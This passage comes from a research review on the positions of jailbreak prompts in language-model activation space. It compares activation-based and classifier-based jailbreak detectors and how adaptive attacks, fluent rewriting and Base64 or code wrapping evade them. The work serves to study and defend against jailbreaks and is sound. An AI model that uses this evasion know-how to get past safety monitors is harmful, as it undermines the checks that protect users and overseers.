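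The contest interpretation is reasonable, but ranks have the same weakness as *τ*. If the nearest harmless example is 100 units away and the nearest harmful one is 101 units away, the harmless example still ranks first, even though the prompt isn't close to either. The plot therefore shows which group a jailbreak is nearer to at each layer, but not whether it lies within that group.

The paths also complicate claim A. Harmless prompts usually stay near other harmless prompts at every layer, so a prompt that starts near harmful prompts and ends near harmless ones has an unusual path, even if its position at each layer is ordinary. AutoDAN prompts could therefore be out-of-distribution in the combined space of all the layers but not in that of any single layer.

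Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that one family of purpose-built suffixes occupied a region of Llama 3 8B's activations where neither harmless nor plainly harmful prompts normally fall. At layer 18 these suffixes were between the two groups, and by the final layer, 32, they had moved towards the harmful one.

This is the clearest evidence for claim A inside a model, although it concerns a small set of numbers derived from the activations rather than the full space. The empty region here is a gap between two groups, whereas Gao and colleagues propose a remote region with thousands of directions leading into it. The refusal boundary has to pass through the gap, but the training examples on either side don't determine exactly where, so claim B is quite plausible there.

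The fluent, machine-rewritten prompts from PAIR landed close to harmless prompts, and therefore in a different place from the suffixes. Both kinds were measured in the same model, at the same layers and with the same method.

### What separates successful attempts from failures

Most of these comparisons are between jailbreaks and plain requests, but testing Claim C requires comparing jailbreak attempts that work with similar attempts that don't.

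Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, made this comparison on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 attempts in total, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. The methods' median success rate ranged from 2% to 26% depending on the model, so there were many failures to compare with the successes.

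They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. The probes used activations from the last prompt token, before the model wrote anything. When the test attempts came from the same methods as the training attempts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

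The probes did much worse on attack methods they hadn't been trained on. Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. This can happen if, for example, the nine attacks tend to succeed when some activation is high and the tenth when it is low. A probe trained on the nine would then be wrong about the tenth more often than right. Probes transferred better on one Mistral model, which the researchers describe as lacking explicit safety training.

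Poor transfer is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of either explanation. If every successful jailbreak landed among harmless prompts, closeness to those prompts should have helped predict success for all ten attacks. If success depended only on distance from the harmful cluster, that distance should have helped predict it for all ten. An empty region with many directions leading into it is somewhat easier to reconcile with the result, since each attack could leave the harmful cluster in its own direction and a probe might learn only the directions in its training data. Kirch and colleagues also note that their probes may have been too simple to find a universal feature.

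The result can be reconciled with Coalson and Hong's finding that six very different attacks all reduced activity along the same refusal direction. Coalson and Hong looked for what attacks have in common, while these probes were meant to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. If nearly every attempt reduces activity along the refusal direction somewhat, the size of the reduction may not determine whether an attack succeeds.

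Kirch and colleagues then used their probes to shift activations. Shifting them towards predicted jailbreak success made the models comply with harmful requests more often, and shifting them the other way made the models refuse more. The researchers chose shifts that left scores on a general knowledge test about the same. The same check would have strengthened the random-shift experiment. So a model can lose its tendency to refuse without losing its other abilities, and what the probes detected was at least partly a cause of jailbreak success.

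### Equally strange suffixes with very different success rates

Optimised suffixes allow a closer test of claim C, because the same search can produce many suffixes of the same length and general appearance. If a suffix works because it is strange, similarly strange suffixes should work about equally well.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, collected 1,200 gibberish suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, each optimised for a single harmful request. They then combined each suffix with each of 741 requests, giving nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

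That is a very wide range for strings made in the same way. But the researchers didn't measure perplexity, so the idea that weak and strong suffixes are equally unnatural is an inference. Some suffixes came from intermediate steps of the search, so they may be closer to its starting string, a predictable row of exclamation marks.

To explain the differences, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of a prompt contributes to the model's state just before it answers. Attention adds up vectors from all the earlier tokens. If *Y* is the total and *y* is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

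(*y* · *Y*) / (*Y* · *Y*)

For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the prompt contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest accounts for the other 0.25.

Optimised suffixes were about one and a half times as dominant as other additions of similar length, including formatting instructions, irrelevant facts, hand-written jailbreaks and strings of random words. In some layers, the suffix supplied almost the whole total and the harmful request almost none of it. Strings of random words are also strange text but didn't have this effect, so strangeness alone isn't enough to produce it.

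More dominant suffixes also tended to work on more requests. In one later-middle layer, the rank correlation was 0.55, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The correlation held when the researchers looked only at prompts the model had refused, so success itself doesn't produce it. They also found evidence that the link is causal. In test sets where 60% of the suffix prompts succeeded, they weakened the largest 1% of the attention contributions from the prompt. The success rate fell to between 9% and 24% on three models, while scores on general tests dropped by at most about two percentage points.

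These results count against claim C if "unusual" means unusual as text, because strings that seem similarly strange had success rates that differed by a factor of ten or more. The claim holds up better if "unusual" means unusual inside the model. Strong suffixes dominate the model's final state to a degree that ordinary prompts rarely do, so they are probably more unusual in this sense than weak ones.

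Even then, a lack of training data may not be why these suffixes work. If the suffix crowds out the harmful request, little information about harm reaches the position where the model begins its answer. The model may then answer as it would a harmless question, which is a behavior it learned well in training. Hand-written jailbreaks had much lower dominance, so they must work at least partly in some other way.

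### Layer, model or attack family

The table compares the three studies that describe positions at different depths in a chat model.

| Study | Attack | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Seven attacks | Closer to harmless prompts, but outside the harmful cluster | Partly overlapping the harmful cluster |
| Zhang and colleagues | AutoDAN | Closer to harmful prompts | Closer to harmless prompts |
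| Derya and Sunar | Purpose-built suffixes | Between the two groups | Closer to harmful prompts |

The layer matters, since jailbreak prompts change position with depth in all three studies. But it can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because they disagree even about the last layers.

The best explanation for the disagreement is that different families of attack land in different places. In the cleanest comparison, by Derya and Sunar, fluent PAIR prompts lay close to harmless prompts, while purpose-built suffixes did not. The squeezing experiment by Gao and colleagues also supports this explanation, since it stopped nearly all the single-request suffixes but few AutoDAN prompts. Their overall finding that jailbreaks occupy their own regions may also depend heavily on the choice of attacks, because about three-quarters of their jailbreak prompts came from attacks that append a suffix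 and fewer than 3% came from PAIR.

Where jailbreak prompts land probably depends on the model too, but the evidence for this is thinner. In Vicuna-7B, harmless and harmful prompts overlapped in most layers. Jain and colleagues found clear clusters in Llama chat models, and in their artificial setting stronger safety training pushed the clusters further apart. Vicuna had no dedicated safety training, so its harmful region may be unusually poorly defined. However, the two studies also used different prompts and measures, which could also explain the difference. All of these models are small and open, and nobody has published comparable measurements for the best-defended models of 2026.

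Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements rather than the models or attacks. *τ* and neighbour ranks show which group a jailbreak is closer to, and the ball shows only whether it is near the centre of the harmful group. None of these can show that a jailbreak is in an empty region. A better measure would be the distance from a jailbreak to its nearest harmless prompts, divided by the usual distance between a harmless prompt and its nearest neighbours. Researchers could calculate this ratio at every layer, separately for successful and failed attempts. A ratio near 1 would place a jailbreak among harmless prompts. If the ratio were well above 1, and the same ratio calculated with harmful prompts were also high, the jailbreak would be in an empty region.

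## Detectors that measure distance from normal activations

Anyone who runs a model can record the activations each prompt produces and block prompts whose activations are too far from normal. This is claim D applied inside the model. Such a detector could catch attacks that a perplexity filter misses, because a fluent jailbreak may still produce unusual activations. But it can work only on attacks with unusual activations, and an attacker who knows about the detector may be able to bring an attack's activations closer to normal.

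### Mahalanobis distance

Many of these detectors use Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the mean of a group, relative to how much the group varies in that direction:

*D*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Here *μ* is the group's mean and Σ is its covariance matrix, which contains each coordinate's variance and how the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by its coordinate's variance.

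Suppose the mean is (0, 0), with a variance of 100 horizontally and 1 vertically. The point (10, 0) has a score *D* of √(10²/100) = 1, while (0, 5) has a score of √(5²/1) = 5. The point (10, 0) is much more typical of the group, even though it is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance. If the group follows a bell curve, the logarithm of the density falls by *D*²/2 from its value at the mean, so the density at (10, 0) is about 160,000 times that at (0, 5).

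The vertical direction here resembles a direction off the data manifold, because the data hardly vary along it and even a short step counts as unusual. Stretching or rotating the coordinates doesn't change the distance, so the simplest cases of Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density don't apply. Nonlinear changes of representation still affect the distance.

The covariance of normal activations is hard to estimate in high dimensions. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and researchers may have only a few hundred prompts to estimate them from. They therefore pull the estimate towards a simpler matrix, or first reduce the activations to a few dimensions.

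A detector that uses every activation can also miss small differences. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that harmless and jailbreak prompts produce activations of broadly similar average size, with consistent differences only in particular places. Suppose normal activations follow a bell curve in 4,096 dimensions, and a jailbreak shifts 10 of them by three standard deviations each. A detector that uses all 4,096 and flags 5% of normal prompts would catch only about 26% of these jailbreaks, because random variation in the other dimensions hides the shift. A detector that uses only the right 10 would catch nearly all of them, but choosing those 10 takes some knowledge of what attacks or harmful prompts look like.

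### The record on images

The off-manifold account of adversarial images led directly to detectors. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) start from the assumption that adversarial images don't lie on the data manifold. Their detector looks at the last hidden layer of a classifier. For an image that the classifier calls a cat, it adds up

exp(−distance² / *σ*²)

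over all the training images of cats, where *σ* sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades. A low total, called the kernel density, means that the image is far from the known cats.

Feinman and colleagues recognised that this measure fails if an adversarial image lands close to the wrong class, so they also measured how much the classifier's output varies when they switch off random neurons. On handwritten digits, the two measures together had an AUROC of 92.6%. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal input, so guessing scores 50%.

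*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used Mahalanobis distance instead. The method computes the mean of a classifier's features for each class and one covariance matrix for all the classes, then scores each image by its distance from the nearest class. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the simplest version caught 54.5% of house-number photographs. Combining several layers and slightly adjusting each image before scoring raised this to 96.4%. Generative models had assigned these house-number photographs higher likelihood than images like those they were trained on, so distance in a classifier's features can succeed where likelihood fails. The full method also caught 95.8% of adversarial images from one strong attack.

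Results like these may not hold when the attacker knows about the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-evaluated ten detectors from seven papers, including those of Feinman and colleagues. Six of the ten were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

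A network trained to recognise adversarial digits caught 98.5% of those from an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, and on average had to change the images only 10% more. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties researchers had considered intrinsic to adversarial images are not intrinsic. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images had a higher kernel density than the images they were made from, the opposite of what the off-manifold assumption predicts.

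### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to distrust strong claims about detectors. Suppose a detector accepts an original image and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance *ε* of the original. Tramèr proves that one can turn this detector into a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within *ε*/2.

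The classifier runs the detector on the altered image and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within *ε*/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The original is within this range, so the search always finds an image. The image it finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the original, where every label the detector gives is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

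This lets researchers compare detectors with classifiers. If a CIFAR-10 detector is 90% accurate against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, there must be a classifier that is 90% accurate against changes of up to 4/255. The best known classifier at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known.

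The theorem leaves room for an efficient detector to exist even where no efficient robust classifier does, because the search that turns a detector into a classifier takes far too much computation to be practical. The argument is mainly useful for checking whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. Turning the detector into a classifier needs no extra training data, and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. A detector whose claimed results imply a record-breaking classifier therefore deserves extra scrutiny.

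The theorem also doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks, which needn't stay within a fixed distance of an original prompt. But tests against uninformed attackers can still greatly overstate how well a jailbreak detector works.

### What language-model detectors treat as normal

To build a detector for a language model, researchers usually choose some activations, fit a description of normal prompts to a calibration set, and set the distance threshold so that a known share of normal prompts, often 5%, exceeds it. The detectors differ mainly in what they treat as normal, and none of the recent ones below relies on harmless prompts alone.

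The simplest design measures Mahalanobis distance at a single layer. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 that screens prompts for a larger model. The detector averages each prompt's vectors at the second-to-last layer. From these averages it computes one mean for safe prompts, another for plainly unsafe ones, and a shared covariance matrix. It then flags any prompt that is too far from both means. It caught 95.5% of jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

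That result is strong, but it is not a pure test of claim D. During fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues also used jailbreak examples to train the model to separate unusual prompts from ordinary ones, so this training created some of the distance between jailbreaks and normal prompts.

### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar used the gap they found between harmless and harmful prompts to build a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification. It reduces each prompt to 15 numbers, one for each of the last five tokens at each of three layers. Each number is the cosine similarity between the activation vector at that token and layer and the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts.

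The detector fits a mean and covariance to activations from 100 harmless prompts and another pair to activations from 100 plainly harmful ones. A prompt's score is its distance from the nearer group, and the threshold is the 95th percentile of the calibration scores. Plainly harmful requests therefore count as normal, which makes sense if the model reliably refuses them.

The detector's AUROC was 0.99 against the purpose-built suffixes that had inspired its design. It caught all 164 of them at the 5% threshold and 133 (81%) at a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of normal prompts.

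The results for other attacks on the same model, Llama 3 8B, varied widely. The detector caught all 50 prompts from each of five attacks, including Base64 encodings and translations into Zulu. It caught 88% of standard optimised suffixes, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts. This pattern is expected, since PAIR prompts lie close to harmless ones. The results therefore support claim D for encodings and rare languages, at least on this model, but support it much less for fluent rewriting.

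Derya and Sunar also tested adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew every detail of the detector. The best one got past both the detector and the model's refusals 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation as the original attack. Because each attack was tested on about 100 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. They suggest that suppressing refusal makes an attack easier to detect, because it moves the activations away from those of harmless prompts.

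That conflict may be real, but the 7% figure applies only to attacks that search for a suffix. The detector missed 42% of PAIR prompts, which were not adapted to evade it, although some of those may not have obtained a harmful answer. A realistic attacker would presumably start with the kind of attack the detector already misses.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, uses the neighbour ranks they tracked from layer to layer. Its reference set has 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, and at each layer it averages the ranks of the 10 harmless ones nearest to the new prompt. It then fits an isolation forest to the sequences of average ranks for harmless prompts. This algorithm identifies points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. The threshold is again a percentile of the harmless prompts' scores.

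The detector needs no jailbreak examples, but it uses harmful prompts, because a harmless neighbour's rank depends on how many harmful prompts are closer. On Llama 2 7B, it caught 95% of optimised suffixes while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. Its average AUROC across ten attacks and four models was 0.94.

Zhang and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks against this detector and four others on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B. They aimed for a 5% false positive rate on ordinary prompts in every case. The last column comes from a separate test on pseudo-malicious prompts, which sound harmful but are not.

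| Detector | What it examines | Adaptive attacks caught, Llama 2 / Vicuna | Pseudo-malicious prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction | 4% / 0% | 6% |
| SaP | Whether activations leave a learned safe region | 0% / 0% | 3% |
| HSF | Last-layer activations, with a small classifier | 28% / 0% | 32% |
| GradSafe | The model's gradients | 12% / 0% | 9% |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | Neighbour ranks across all layers | 76% / 85% | 2% |

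Of the other four detectors, SaP is the closest to claim D because it flags prompts that leave a normal region, but it caught none of the adaptive attacks. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics did far better. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 17% of the adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and 13% of those on Vicuna both evaded it and got a harmful answer. They multiplied the success rate by the share of attacks that evaded detection, which assumes that successful attacks are as easy to detect as failed ones.

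The figures may also be imprecise. Across 27 variations of the adaptive attacks on Llama 2, detection ranged from 29% to 100%, and rates of 76% and 95% each appeared four times. Such repeats would be unlikely if each variation included hundreds of attacks, so each probably used only a few dozen. In the variation with 29% detection, most of the attacks failed to get a harmful answer.

In both papers, the detector's inventors also designed the attacks on it, and they tested only open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Derya and Sunar acknowledge that adaptive attacks have bypassed other activation monitors, including out-of-distribution detectors. Withstanding adaptive attacks designed by independent researchers would be much stronger evidence that these two detectors are harder to bypass than those monitors.

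### An outside test, and a detector of new attacks

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, tested Manifold Trajectory Kinetics independently, but without adaptive attacks. They replayed streams of attack prompts from ten sources, including several recent methods, on Llama 2 7B. The detector blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded, much less than its 95% on optimised suffixes. The wider range of attacks probably explains part of the difference.

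The detector flagged 62% of all prompts, successful or not, in streams containing only attacks that Qian and colleagues treated as known. It may therefore catch failed attacks more easily than successful ones, although the two figures come from different mixtures of attacks. If so, multiplying the success rate by the share of all prompts that escape detection would understate the danger.

Qian and colleagues' own method reverses the usual reference distribution by treating known attacks as normal and looking for new ones. For each known attack method, they reduce the activations to at most 32 numbers, fit a mean and covariance, and set aside *n* calibration prompts. A new prompt then gets a conformal p-value for that method:

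*p* = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far from the mean) / (*n* + 1)

If there are 99 calibration prompts and 4 of them are at least as far away as the new prompt, *p* is 5/100, or 0.05. A single small *p* is weak evidence, so the test averages −log *p* over the last 10 prompts for each known method. If the prompts come from a known method, the average for that method should be about 1. The test raises an alarm only if the average exceeds a threshold three times in a row even for the best-matching method. One set of experiments used a threshold of 2.386, which corresponds to typical p-values of about 0.09. The researchers set the threshold using only known attacks.

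In streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to an unseen attack halfway through, this test detected the change 46% of the time, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected it 65% of the time. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known attack. New attacks were hard to detect when their activations resembled those of some known attack (the correlation between separation and detection rate was 0.98). Qian and colleagues did not test a fully adaptive attacker.

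This method can supplement a jailbreak detector but can't replace one, because a stream of harmless questions would presumably also look unlike every known attack. When Qian and colleagues had an alarm trigger stricter review of every later prompt in the stream, the share of successful attacks blocked rose from 39.7% to 47.1% with the windowed test and to 49.7% with the cumulative one. In calculating these gains, they assumed that the review would stop every harmful answer.

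### Watching the answer instead of the prompt

If a jailbreak prompt's activations lie among those of harmless prompts, a detector may work better once the model starts answering. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrajGuard* that the activations of jailbreak and harmless prompts often overlapped at the last prompt token, but that the jailbreak activations drifted towards the harmful region as the model wrote its answer. The drift took more than 37 tokens on Llama 2 7B but was almost immediate on Vicuna-7B.

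The detector fits one distribution to 8,000 harmless instructions and another to 10,000 harmful ones. At each token, it subtracts the distance to the harmful group from the distance to the harmless group, then smooths the result over recent tokens and eight layers. If the score stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, a language model reads the partial answer and decides whether to stop the response.

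Subtracting the two distances makes the score measure which group a passage is closer to, rather than how unusual the passage is. A strange but harmless passage might be 50 units from both groups. A detector of unusual activations would flag it, but here the score is 50 − 50 = 0. The method is more like a classifier that separates two known groups than a test of claim D, and it can work even if harmful answers lie in densely populated regions.

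### Pseudo-malicious prompts and changing traffic

Harmless prompts that mention crime or violence tend to produce activations near those of harmful requests, so a detector that treats only harmless prompts as normal may flag them. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics flagged just 2% of such prompts. However, the test prompts came from OR-Bench, which also supplied 200 of the 800 harmless reference prompts. The detector flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, so it apparently treated OR-Bench prompts as more normal than ordinary ones. A fairer test would take the prompts that mention crime or violence from a different source.

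Adding OR-Bench prompts to the other detectors' training data lowered their false alarms in most cases, but often made them miss more attacks. For example, SaP's false alarm rate on these prompts fell from 3% to 1%, but the share of optimised suffixes it caught fell from 73% to 41%.

A threshold can also become outdated. A threshold set at the 95th percentile of calibration scores gives 5% false positives only if later prompts come from the same distribution, but people's questions change with the news, the school year and the products that use the model.

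Distance in many dimensions is especially sensitive to such changes. Suppose normal prompts follow a bell curve, and new traffic varies 10% more in every direction than the calibration prompts did. With 15 numbers per prompt, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 15%. With 4,096, the detector flags nearly everything, because the calibration prompts lie in a thin shell and the new prompts fall outside it. Real activations don't follow this model exactly, but the example is a good reason to prefer a few well-chosen numbers.

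The choice of reference prompts also affected detection performance. When Zhang and colleagues drew them from one harmless and one harmful collection instead of a mixture, the average AUROC on Llama 2 fell from about 0.94 to 0.88. Liu and colleagues warn that their detector may need recalibration for specialised fields such as medicine and law.

### How rare attacks turn small error rates into many false alarms

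Researchers usually test detectors on roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, but real traffic may contain very few attacks. If a million prompts include 100 attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts would catch 95 attacks and raise about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 527 would be a real attack.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but not enough. At the 1% false positive rate that Derya and Sunar report, their detector would catch 81 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If a detector caught 95% of attacks, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one harmless prompt in 10,500, for half its alarms to be real. To show a rate this low with 95% confidence, testers would need to run the detector on about 32,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. Derya and Sunar tested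 theirs on 100 harmless prompts and 100 plainly harmful ones.

The high precision that Yang and colleagues report would also fall if attacks were rare. If half of their test prompts were jailbreaks, 96.8% precision and a 95.5% detection rate imply a false positive rate of about 3.2%. With 100 attacks per million prompts, precision would then be about 0.3%.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking 50,000 harmless prompts to stop 95 attacks would be unacceptable for most services, but sending them to a second, more accurate check might be acceptable. If that check cleared 99% of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the attacks, about 500 false alarms and 86 catches would remain. Liu and colleagues used a language-model judge as a second check. Their detector raised the false positive rate on harmless test prompts by 18.4 percentage points without the judge and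 by 1 point with it.

### Classifiers trained on harmful content

The main alternative is a classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. It looks for harm directly, so it can detect attacks that aren't unusual. Liu and colleagues compared their detector with two such classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and the newer Qwen3Guard, on 12 attacks. The table shows average attack success rates and then the increase in needless refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts, which they measured on Vicuna.

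| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna-7B | Extra needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 57% | 75% | 75% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20% | 21% | 26% | 24% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen3Guard | 7% | 8% | 9% | 8% | 12.4 points |
| TrajGuard | 2% | 4% | 10% | 5% | 1.5 points |

Qwen3Guard caught nearly as many attacks as the activation-based TrajGuard, and slightly more on Mistral, but it caused many more needless refusals. The comparison gave TrajGuard an advantage, however, because the classifiers received only the prompt, while TrajGuard monitored the answer and could call a language model. A classifier given the answer as well would probably have caught more attacks but taken longer.

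Trained classifiers also have coverage gaps. Yang and colleagues found that Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 50% of the same requests inside a template, 20% inside code and 12% in Base64. This drop resembles mismatched generalisation in safety training, since the classifier had learned mostly from natural language.

The two approaches therefore fail on different inputs, so it makes sense to combine them. When Liu and colleagues used a version of Qwen3Guard with extra training on disguised requests as the judge, the success rate of cipher attacks on Vicuna fell from 13% to 7%. Yang and colleagues instead use distance to find unfamiliar prompts and then update their classifier on them, which took a median of two update steps per new attack. In a live service, someone would have to check the labels before each update, because nearly all the flagged prompts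 would be harmless.
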